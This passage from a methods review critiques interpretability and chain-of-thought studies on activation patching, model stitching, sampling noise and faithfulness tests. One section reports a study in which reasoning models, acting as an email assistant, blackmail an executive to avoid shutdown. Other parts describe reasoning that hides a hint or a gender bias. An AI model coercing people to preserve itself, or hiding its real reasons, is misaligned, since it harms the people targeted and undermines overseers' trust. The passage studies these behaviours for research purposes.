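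If the patch replaced the last layer's output, it copied the donor's whole final state, so the patched answer had to be the donor's answer. In that case, the 57.1% correction rate is just the share of pairs in which the donor's answer was also right for the other question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* concludes that the donor's activation is causally sufficient to correct more than half of the errors. That could be true even if the patch supplied every corrected answer, so it is not evidence that the model had an unused answer of its own.

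The experiments that changed the question are better evidence that the model has information it doesn't use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 26% when asked in yes/no form whether one thing caused another, and 99% when it chose between the two possible directions of causation, labelled A and B. The letters alone did not produce this improvement, since accuracy stayed below 40% when A meant "Yes, it causes it" and B meant "No, it does not". No donor supplied an answer in these experiments, so the model must have extracted something useful from the story. But choosing a direction is an easier question, because both options state that one of the two things causes the other.

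Changes to the prompt can also supply an answer. When the researchers put worked examples before one version of the question, the share of yes answers rose from 11% to 79%. The paper attributes this gain to a general rule that the model learned from the examples.

### Exchanging parts of two checkpoints

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, avoids some of these problems by running the same prompt through two checkpoints of a model and replacing activations in one with activations from the other. He compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions that had received *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If post-training corrects a judgement, exchanging parts of the two checkpoints can show where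 the correction lies.

One judgement was whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", is true. Laubrock measured performance by how well the model's preference for one answer over the other separated the two kinds of statement:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here AUC is the probability that the model favours "True" more strongly for a randomly chosen true statement than for a randomly chosen false one, and z converts that probability into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to rank false statements above true ones. An intervention that pushes every answer equally towards "True" leaves d′ unchanged. Laubrock also calculated d′ over all the statements, not just the model's errors, so an intervention that damages correct judgements lowers the score.

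Probes at the last token separated true from false negated statements perfectly in all six base models, but some models' answers did not. The answers of base OLMo 2 7B had a d′ of 0.80, and those of base Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised d′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the maximum for this dataset, for Apertus. The base models of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B were already at the maximum, so their answers needed no correction.

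Laubrock trained a different probe on statements without a negation and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, it ranked false statements above true ones. The probe's direction seems to have recorded whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". A probe trained directly on negated statements could still tell true from false, so whether a model "has" the information depends partly on what the probe was trained on.

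Laubrock used *model stitching* to locate the correction in the network. This method joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and it works here because both checkpoints come from the same weights. OLMo 2 and Apertus both still judged negations well when the first 8 of their 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one. When the first 16 came from the base model, d′ fell to 0.38 in OLMo 2 and −0.94 in Apertus. The correction therefore depended mainly on changes in layers 9 to 16.

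Patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model shows which parts of the prompt carry the correction. At layer 16, patching the tokens after the statement raised OLMo 2's base model from 0.63 to 3.26 and Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15. These tokens may already carry the fine-tuned model's answer by that layer, so the result does not show that the base model had represented the statement properly. Patching only the statement's own tokens is a better test because the base model's upper layers still have to process them. The table gives the largest share of the improvement that this patch transferred at any layer.

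| Model | Base model's d′ | Post-trained model's d′ | Largest share from the statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 45% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 19% |

In OLMo 2, the base model's upper layers could use the corrected statement very well. Fine-tuning had therefore changed what the model represented, even though a probe on the last token was already perfect before fine-tuning. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so it was not just due to the question changing how the model processed the statement. In Apertus, most of the correction appeared in the tokens after the statement, which fits a model that represents the truth but reads it out incorrectly. The Gemma results are less certain because the base models gave only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability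 to "True" and "False" together.

### When a combined model beats both parents

Laubrock also asked the models whether people or AI systems had written various German texts. Post-training lowered d′ on this judgement by 0.34 on average, even though probes could tell the two kinds of text apart. For short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73 without using any model's activations. A probe's success may therefore show only that the model "has" the information in the weak sense that the prompt contained it.

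Models stitched together from base and fine-tuned layers did something that neither checkpoint does by itself, though stitching seemed to repair some of the damage from fine-tuning. For summaries of textbook chapters, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. Putting the first 8 base layers under the fine-tuned upper layers raised d′ to 0.59. Putting a single fine-tuned layer under the base model's other layers gave 0.73, better than either original, and using 8 fine-tuned layers gave −0.50, worse than either.

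As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested whether the combinations could judge the truth of ordinary factual statements, a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected. Every combination stayed within 0.08 of the range between its two parents, so stitching does not disrupt every judgement. On the textbook summaries, 6 of the 18 Apertus combinations and 4 of the 18 OLMo 2 combinations fell reliably outside their parents' range.

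Laubrock points out that this control is weak because the models judged ordinary facts well above chance but were close to chance on the textbook summaries, where small disturbances can easily reorder the texts. The right control would have been another judgement on which the models performed near chance and which fine-tuning had not affected, but he did not run one. The same objection applies to any study that tests its method on a task the model does well and then uses it on a task where the model often fails.

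Laubrock also tried *steering*, which adds a chosen vector to an activation. He shifted the last token's activation along the direction that separates true from false negated statements, and compared the effect with that of shifts along 100 control directions. The shift moved the answers the right way by more than the controls did in the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but had no reliable effect in the base versions. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check, since a model that judges well will almost inevitably have different activations for the two answers just before it gives them.

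He concludes that post-training changed how models derive a judgement from information they already represent. The patching experiments supported the stronger claim, that post-training leaves the representation of the text unchanged, only for authorship in OLMo 2. For negated statements, the text's representation changed in all four models he traced. From the middle of the network onward, the difference between checkpoints was in the tokens after the text. It may have come from the text in earlier layers, since patching shows only where the difference is at a given layer.

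### Routes that the model does not normally use

A patch can correct an answer by combining two unrelated parts of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when a researcher replaces an activation's value along only one direction. A small example is enough to reproduce the effect.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and the model answers yes if b is greater than 1 and no otherwise. On every ordinary prompt, b is 0, so the model answers no. The number a is 2 for clearly worded questions and −2 for confusing ones, but the later layers don't use it. A researcher takes a confusing question as the base input and a clear one as the source input. The right answer to both is yes, so the model gets both wrong.

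| Activation | a | b | b − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | −2 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Source run | 2 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Base run after patching along the diagonal | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

She patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch adds (p_source − p_base)v to the base activation, where p is an activation's position along v. Here p is √2 for the source and −√2 for the base, so the patch adds 2√2 · v, or (2, 2). The patched activation is (0, 2), and the answer becomes yes.

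The wording never affects the model's answer, even though the correction suggests that the model lacked only the clear wording. Both runs had b = 0. Patching along v turns the difference in a, which the model ignores, into a change in b. Such a component is *dormant*, meaning that it never varies on ordinary prompts but changes the answer when activated. Patching a alone, b alone or the whole activation would change nothing. If patching along one direction works but patching the whole activation fails, the researcher should suspect a dormant route, although the whole activation could also fail because it brings in something harmful.

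Methods such as DAS are prone to this because they search for whatever direction produces the predicted answer. On the recipient task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP block that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier circuit research had found that this block contributed almost nothing to the task. They found similar cases in factual recall, and they argue that the problem should be common in MLP blocks that lie between two components exchanging information. They consider the problem less likely in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and there they found a direction that passed further tests of the mechanism.

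The defenders' reply that such effects depend on how one defines causation has some merit, since b does control the answer in the example. But the claim that the model had the right answer and failed to use it is about the unpatched run, where b carried no information.

The 2025 paper *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example with *mean-difference patching*, which adds the average difference between two classes of activation. The example's small network sums the outputs of three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the total is above zero. On natural inputs, only the first two units ever respond, and only to class A. Patching two inputs from class B switches both to A, but for different reasons that the network's final output doesn't reveal. One switches because the first unit responds, as it would for a natural member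 of class A. The other switches because the third unit responds, which never happens on natural inputs, while the first two stay at zero.

Such a patch can also have effects that appear only later. In an extended version of the example, the model classifies the patched input as A in some contexts but as a third class, C, in others where it would not classify any natural input as C. A correction that works on one prompt may therefore introduce an error when the surrounding text changes.

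An unusual activation does not always invalidate a repair. The paper calls a departure from the natural range harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, or if the activation stays within a region that the network treats the same way. To test whether the unusual value caused the repair, a researcher can move the patched activation back into the range that natural inputs produce. In the example with the silent unit, this reverses the switch to class A.

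She can also penalise unusual activations during the search. In the paper's Alpaca price-range experiment, a small penalty moved the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. The paper gives no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, so a high IIA with natural-looking activations is reassuring but not conclusive.

### Testing a repair

The most direct way to check whether a patch supplied the answer is to vary the donor's answer and its content separately. Suppose the model wrongly says yes, and a patch from a matched donor changes this to no. One test is to patch from unrelated questions that the model answers with no. If these correct as many errors, the matched donor's content was not needed. Another test is to patch from matched questions that the model answers with yes. If these still change the answer to no, the patch cannot merely have copied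 the donor's answer. Random donors show how many corrections come from disturbance alone, provided they have the same mix of yes and no answers as the matched donors.

Researchers should also apply the same patch to prompts that the model already answers correctly. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, every patching condition used only prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. If the 42 errors came from the set of 80, correcting 24 of them would raise overall accuracy only if the patch spoiled fewer than 24 of the 38 correct answers. The donors for the correctly answered prompts should follow the same matching rule, and that rule must not depend on knowing which answers are wrong, because the correction would then come partly from the labels rather than the model.

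The more patches a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one will correct an error by chance. If patching from a random donor corrects 20% of errors at any one layer, and the results at different layers are independent, then patching at least one of ten layers will correct about 89% of errors. A researcher who counts an error as repaired when a patch at any layer works should apply the same rule to patches from random donors. Alternatively, she can choose the layer and direction on one set of prompts and test them on another.

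An experiment by Laubrock shows that the new prompts should include a different kind of material. He fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgements about who had written a news text, with correct labels in one version and random labels in another. The table gives d′ for texts not used in training.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
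| News from the same source as the training texts | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

On the first three kinds of text, the training seems to have repaired the model's judgements, and the random labels rule out practice with the question as the explanation. On chat messages, the same training made the model's judgements worse than chance, although a probe could still tell who wrote those messages about as well as before. The signs that distinguish AI-written news from human news are reversed in the chats, and the model's answers followed the news pattern. Across 300 messages, the answers correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe fitted to news in the base model, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The model had learned to use information that it already represented, but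 that information was a guide to authorship only in some kinds of text.

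## Answers that change from run to run

Models that reason at length usually sample their words, so an answer that changes after an edit might have changed anyway.

Repeat-run disagreement measures how often that happens. If a model gives answer i with probability p_i, two independent runs both give it with probability p_i². Adding these up gives the chance that the runs agree, so

disagreement = 1 − Σ p_i²

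If a model gives four answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the chance that two independent runs give different answers is 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 48%. A researcher who runs the prompt once before and once after an edit that has no effect will see the answer change almost half the time.

Task accuracy does not determine how often a model's answers differ between runs. A model with 70% accuracy may always answer 70% of prompts correctly and repeat the same wrong answer on each of the others, so its answers never change. Or it may answer each prompt correctly in 70% of runs, in which case two runs on the same prompt disagree at least 42% of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure disagreement on each prompt and then average.

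Subtracting this baseline from the observed rate of change is not quite enough. Suppose an edit makes the four-answer model give its favourite answer every time. A run before the edit and a run after it then differ 30% of the time, so fewer answers change than if the edit had done nothing. The remedy is to measure disagreement after the edit too. With q_i for the new probabilities,

(1 − Σ p_i q_i) − ½(1 − Σ p_i²) − ½(1 − Σ q_i²) = ½ Σ (p_i − q_i)²

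In the example, this is 0.30 − 0.24 − 0 = 0.06. The result is zero only when the edit leaves every probability unchanged. Estimating it takes at least two runs with the edit and two without.

### Distances between samples

With more runs, a researcher can compare the two distributions of answers directly. Two common measures are KL divergence and the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each answer. The total variation distance equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

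Both measures are positive even when the edit does nothing, because two finite samples almost never contain the same number of each answer. Neither measure can be negative, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel. The table shows roughly the values to expect if the four-answer model above runs on the same prompt in both conditions.

| Runs per condition | Average total variation distance | Average KL divergence |
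|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | Often infinite |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The KL figures come from an approximation. When there is no effect, the KL estimate averages about (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of possible answers and n and m are the numbers of runs in the two conditions. The estimate becomes infinite when an answer appears in one sample and never in the other, so researchers usually add a small constant to every count.

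Testing more prompts does not remove this bias. With 30 runs per condition, the distance averaged over 1,000 such prompts would be very close to 0.14, even though the edit affected none of them. The researcher needs to compare this average with a null value, the average expected when the edit has no effect.

A *permutation test* checks whether chance could explain the distance between the answers from two conditions. The researcher pools the answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance, then repeats this shuffle several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. Suppose a model is right in 21 of 30 runs before an edit and 15 of 30 after it. About 19% of shuffles would give a gap at least that wide, so the 20-point drop is weak evidence that the edit had an effect. With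 100 runs per condition and counts of 70 and 50, fewer than 1% of shuffles would give a gap that wide.

She can also run the unaltered prompt twice as many times and compare one half of those runs with the other. Each half must be as large as the edited sample, because splitting 30 unaltered runs into two groups of 15 would give a null distance of about 0.2, too high for a comparison between samples of 30. If she makes the two halves at different times, their distance also includes variation from hardware and batching. If she had made all the unaltered runs on one day and all the edited runs on the next, a permutation test would count that variation as an effect of the edit.

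### Resampling a chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A researcher can test which of its sentences affect the answer by cutting the text at a chosen point and letting the model continue many times. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten competition-style mathematics problems. They took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem, averaging 144 sentences per chain, and compared two measures of a sentence's importance.

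*Forced-answer importance* measures how much a sentence changes the answers a model gives when it is interrupted and made to answer at once. It is the KL divergence between 100 answers forced before the sentence and 100 forced after it. Sentences that carry out calculations scored highest. But the measure misses the importance of a sentence that sets up a useful calculation the model hasn't done yet.

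To measure *counterfactual importance*, Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning. One set of 100 runs keeps the sentence and continues from it. The other set starts just before the sentence, so the model writes a new one in its place. A run provides little evidence of the sentence's effect if the replacement means nearly the same thing, so they kept only runs where the similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences was below the median.

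By this measure, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reconsidered an earlier step. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal, and accuracy over the resampled runs jumped. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of this sentence. The ranking of sentence types was similar in a second model, which had 8 billion parameters.

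Sampling noise probably does not explain that ranking. Calculation sentences seldom had sufficiently different replacements, so fewer of their runs remained after the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates based on fewer than about ten different replacements vary widely, but such estimates are also too high on average. With four possible answers and 100 runs containing the sentence, an unimportant sentence would have an estimated divergence of about 0.05 if 50 replacement runs remained, and about 0.17 if only 10 did. Noise should therefore have made calculations look more important than plans.

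### Sentences that come back

Removing a sentence from a chain of thought does not stop the model from writing the same thing two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times at every sentence.

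When a removed sentence reappeared in similar words, they resampled again from that point. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds needed to get rid of it. They then calculated *counterfactual++ importance*, which compares runs that contain the sentence with runs in which nothing similar appears later.

Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than for any other type of sentence. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. All types of sentence had looked about equally important under the ordinary counterfactual measure.

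The high score for plans needs careful interpretation because counterfactual++ importance selects runs by what happens after the intervention. Suppose a researcher removes a sentence in which the model plans to blackmail the executive, then resamples 100 times. In 40 runs the model thinks of the plan again and carries it out. In the other 60 the plan never returns, but 6 of them still end in blackmail by another route. The blackmail rate after removing the sentence is therefore 46%, but it is only 10% in the runs without the plan. The 10% figure mostly reflects that a model rarely commits blackmail when it never plans to. Having fewer plan-free runs also increases the upward bias in the estimated divergence, so sampling noise raises the score for plans.

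The low scores for survival statements are harder to attribute to selection, since runs with and without them ended in much the same way. With 100 runs per condition and an undecided two-way choice, noise alone would produce scores of about 0.01, and these scores are lower. The outcome may have been nearly settled by then, or smoothing may have lowered the estimates. The result is supported by a second finding, that inserting survival statements had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues still don't treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because a model's internal reasons may not appear in its text.

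They also compared two ways of inserting a sentence that might deter blackmail, such as an expression of doubt. *Off-policy* sentences were handwritten or came from another model or another chain of thought, and their effects clustered near zero. To get *on-policy* sentences, the researchers sampled continuations at the chosen point until one expressed the intended idea. Some of these reduced the blackmail rate by up to 100%. Choosing among samples does not bias the result, because what the model writes next depends only on the text so far, so inserting the same sentence by hand would have the same effect.

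The immediate effects were less consistent across tasks. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of on-policy ones. On mathematics problems, it ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of on-policy ones. An on-policy sentence is also available only if the model sometimes writes it, so if a model never expresses doubt at a given point, there is no on-policy sentence of doubt to insert there.

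### Problems the model solves only sometimes

Researchers usually prefer tasks that the model does well, but those who use resampling prefer tasks on which its answers vary. If a model always reaches the same answer, removing any one sentence will seem to have no effect. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For a study of CV screening, Macar and colleagues chose a model and eight prompts on which its yes/no decisions varied, and wrote that their approach "hinges on variability".

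This makes a sentence's importance depend on how often the model solves the problem. Accuracy just before a sentence is the average of the accuracies after all the sentences the model might write there. Suppose it has two equally likely ways to continue. On a problem it solves 50% of the time, one could always lead to a correct answer and the other never. On a problem it solves 95% of the time, the worse continuation can't reduce accuracy below 90%. The same planning step could look decisive on the first problem and trivial on the second, even if the model uses it the same way on both. Comparing importance scores between models of different accuracy has the same flaw as comparing raw drops in accuracy after an ablation.

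Choosing a chain of thought by its final answer also guarantees that resampled accuracy will change along it. On a problem that the model solves half the time, resampled accuracy starts at about 50% and must rise to about 100% by the end of a correct chain or fall to about zero by the end of an incorrect one. Resampling shows where the change happens and whether it is sudden or gradual, but any chain chosen this way would contain sentences that seem to matter.

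Some apparent jumps will be noise. At 50% accuracy, the difference between two estimates based on 100 runs each has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout a chain of 144 sentences, about eight sentences would still appear to raise or lower it by at least 14 points. A claim about one sentence therefore needs either a correction for the number of sentences tested or a fresh set of runs at that point.

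In the CV study, Macar and colleagues allocated runs differently, generating 500 chains of thought for each CV and candidate name, resampling only once from each sentence, and grouping similar sentences. One resample per sentence was enough because they measured the signed change in the rate of "yes", and errors in that change cancel out when averaged over many sentences. Averaging KL divergences from single runs would have produced mostly bias. Sentences calling the candidate too senior often lowered the chance of an interview, whereas a reminder that the question was only whether to interview raised it by up to 7.5 points.

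Their choice of examples matters in another experiment, which traced how a misleading hint affects reasoning. They selected 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint raised the rate of the hinted wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points, based on 100 runs with the hint and 100 without. If a model gave that answer 20% of the time with or without the hint, a question would pass this test by chance about 3% of the time. They then took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved its opening sentences to a prompt that had no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual.

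They conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions. The gradual rise fits that view, but the rise itself was inevitable, because any chain of thought that ends in a given answer must eventually lead there. A useful control would be chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those showed an equally gradual rise, the shape would be a feature of the model's reasoning in general. (Tests of whether a model admits to using a hint need a further correction for chance.)

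### Majority votes and a chance rate

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to write reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict their answer to an altered question. In many of their experiments, the alteration removes a cue, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. If the model's answer changes between the two versions only because of run-to-run noise, training could reward it for reporting an influence that the cue did not have.

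They reduce the noise mainly by decoding greedily, raising the temperature only when the model fails to produce a valid answer. Greedy decoding still gave varying answers when they ran the simulator through an online service, so they usually take the majority vote of three answers. They do the same for the task model's answers to altered questions on several datasets where that model was often uncertain.

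Majority voting helps most when a model's answers are already fairly consistent. With two options, a model that chooses one of them 90% of the time gives different answers in 18% of pairs of runs, and taking the majority of three runs as each answer reduces this to about 5%. If the model chooses one option only 60% of the time, disagreement falls from 48% to 46%. Voting also hides real effects, because an edit that lowers an answer's probability from 90% to 60% will usually leave the majority unchanged.

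Hase and Potts also report a *stochastic flip rate*, which is how often repeated runs disagree on questions without a cue. The rate was 4% for gpt-oss-120b and 2.1% for Qwen3-235B on two-option general-knowledge questions. The cues used in training changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers, far more than chance could explain, and the cues kept for testing changed 16%.

For changes in one direction, the right comparison is half the flip rate. If the cue has no effect, an answer that changes between runs is equally likely to move towards the cue or away from it. The published flip rate for gpt-oss-120b is 4%, so chance should move about 2% of its answers away from the cue. Hase and Potts treat changes away from the cue as unproductive for training, partly because they occur less often than the full flip rate. But if they occurred in 3% of cases, they would be below that rate and still above the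 2% expected by chance.

An average flip rate can also mislead when researchers look at a subset of answers, because flips may be more common in that subset. One cue attributed an answer to a bully, a source meant to be unreliable. When the cue pointed to the wrong option and the model had chosen that option without it, the model switched to the right answer 23.3% of the time. Chance could account for much of this, even with an average flip rate of 4%. Suppose the model guesses between the options on 8% of questions and never varies on the rest, which also gives a flip rate of 4%. If it is 90% accurate overall, guesses make up 4 of every 10 wrong answers. A second run would correct half of those guesses, so chance alone would correct 20% of the wrong answers. To tell how much of the 23.3% the cue explains, researchers would need the flip rate among questions that the model answered wrongly.

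### Thirty responses and a wide margin

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) deal with noise by accepting only large effects. Their automated system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real user prompts, edits the prompt, and measures whether the edit makes the behaviour more or less common. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

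The system collects 30 responses per condition at temperature 1 and investigates only behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues use the results to construct claims that an edit changes a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard results in between.

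If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit does nothing, chance would produce a 50-point change about once in 7,000 tries with 30 responses per condition, so false alarms would be very rare. With 10 responses per condition, which Karvonen and colleagues used for training data, chance would produce a change that large about 4% of the time. The investigating system tries several edits for each behaviour, so at that sample size some of the striking results could be due to chance.

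The false labels are less certain. An edit that lowers a behaviour's true frequency from 65% to 35% meets the 30-point definition exactly. With 30 responses per condition, its measured change would be 15 points or less about 11% of the time, and the claim would then be labelled false.

The system uses the same 30 responses to identify a behaviour and to estimate its baseline rate. This creates regression to the mean, because some behaviours look more common in those responses than they are. A shift of a few points cannot produce a 50-point change, so the wide margin protects the true labels here too.

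Karvonen and colleagues also filter for reproducibility. They describe each edit by its purpose, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and have an agent write a new version from that description and test it. About 90% of claims pass. The filter removes edits whose effect depends on their exact wording. Sampling more responses to the original edit would not have revealed that dependence.

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that translate a model's activations into readable descriptions. None of the tools helped another AI model predict which edits would change the behaviour. For Gemma, the tools changed AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across 1,294 claims and several settings. The filters could have caused this by removing the cases where the tools help, so they repeated the evaluation on the unfiltered claims and again found no benefit. Unreliable labels make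 it harder for any tool to show a benefit, so the unfiltered result would be weak evidence alone, but it is useful because it agrees with the result on the filtered claims.

### Using the same random numbers twice

All of these methods compare groups of runs, so they can't show what the model would have answered in one particular run if the prompt had been different. To find that out, a researcher has to hold the run's randomness fixed while changing the prompt.

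The *Gumbel-max* construction does this by separating the model's scores from the luck of the draw. For each possible token i, the sampler draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1, converts it to g_i = −log(−log u_i), and adds it to the logit z_i. It then chooses the token with the highest total:

answer = the i with the largest z_i/T + g_i

This gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling at temperature T. The g values contain all the randomness. If the researcher reuses them on an unchanged prompt, every total is the same and the model chooses the same tokens, so repeat-run disagreement falls to zero, apart from rounding effects. If she reuses them on an edited prompt, any difference in the output must start with a change in the logits.

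Oberst and Sontag proposed the construction in 2019 as a causal model for questions such as how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. Chatzi and colleagues applied it to language models in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, also start from text that a model has already written. They draw noise values consistent with that text, intervene on the model, and generate the text again with the same noise.

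But other ways of sharing randomness also give zero disagreement on an unchanged prompt, and the methods give different results on edited prompts. Suppose a model answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and an edit changes these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A simple alternative to Gumbel-max divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per answer, whose length is the answer's probability. It then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and picks the answer whose interval contains it. The order of the intervals is arbitrary.

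| How the two runs share randomness | Changed answers, no edit | Changed answers, with edit | Runs that gave B and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 64% | 68% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max | 0% | 27% | 17% |
| Intervals in the order A, B, C | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Intervals in the order A, C, B | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Suppose the model answered B before the edit. The chance that the edit would have changed that answer is 17%, 50% or 0%, depending on the construction. All the constructions produce the same probabilities before the edit and the same ones after it, so no number of ordinary runs can show which is right.

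Oberst and Sontag justify Gumbel-max by a property they call *counterfactual stability*: a run's answer should change from one to another only if the edit multiplied the second answer's probability by a larger factor than the first's. In the example, the edit left B's probability unchanged, halved A's and doubled C's, so a run that gave B may change to C but never to A. This requirement is reasonable, but it is an assumption about how individual runs behave. It also doesn't single out Gumbel-max, because the construction in the last row of the table satisfies it too.

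A patient's biology is hidden, but a researcher can look up how a computer's sampler uses its random numbers and rerun it with the same ones. She can then determine what that sampler would have produced. However, another sampler could give the same probabilities but different counterfactual outputs, so the answer depends on the sampling software as well as the model.

A safer use of shared noise is to estimate the average change in how often the model gives an answer. This average is the same under every row of the table, so it does not depend on the choice of construction. Sharing noise can make the estimate more precise, much as pairing prompts does when answers are deterministic. For the edit's effect on the rate of answer A, 40 pairs of runs with shared Gumbel noise give as precise an estimate as 100 independent pairs. The gain shrinks in long texts because the two runs continue from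 different contexts once they choose different words, and a single extra word shifts every later word to a position with different noise.

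## Accuracy as a confounder in tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness

Repeated runs can show that an edit to the reasoning changed the answer, but not whether the reasoning is a true account of how the model reached it. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An *incomplete* explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an *unsound* one cites something that did not. In an example they take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It picked the woman in 74% of trials, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it picked the candidate who was now the woman in 70%, but its explanations never credited gender.

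Researchers cannot directly observe a model's real reasons for an answer, so they test its stated reasoning indirectly. In one test, they remove or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning may have played no part. In another, they add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Both tests rely on whether the answer changes, which depends on how well the model can do the task.

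### Answers that survive without reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) popularized the first test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked the model to answer immediately, and recorded how often that answer differed from the one it gave after the full chain. In a variant, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that differed, so a higher score suggests that the model relied more on its reasoning.

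| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, cut short | Score, added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC (Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Across all eight tasks, the score for cutting the chain short falls as accuracy without reasoning rises, with a correlation of about −0.94. The score on ARC (Easy) could hardly have been high, because if a model is right on 96% of questions both with and without reasoning, its two answers can differ on at most 8% of them, whatever role the reasoning played.

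Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model may rely more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. They also cautioned that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful. A person who can add 17 and 25 in her head may still read the total off her written working. Taking the paper away would not change her answer, because she has a second way to get it.

If a model guesses at random among four options on every run, its answer changes in 75% of cases whether or not the reasoning is edited, so the test would rate the reasoning as highly influential. If the model instead picks option A whenever it is unsure, its answer never changes and the same test rates the reasoning as useless. Measuring how often the answer changes between runs without edits identifies the random guesser, but it doesn't help with a capable model that has two routes to the answer.

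Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often a model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. They concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task. The same pattern would appear if large models needed the written steps less.

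### A score that tracks accuracy

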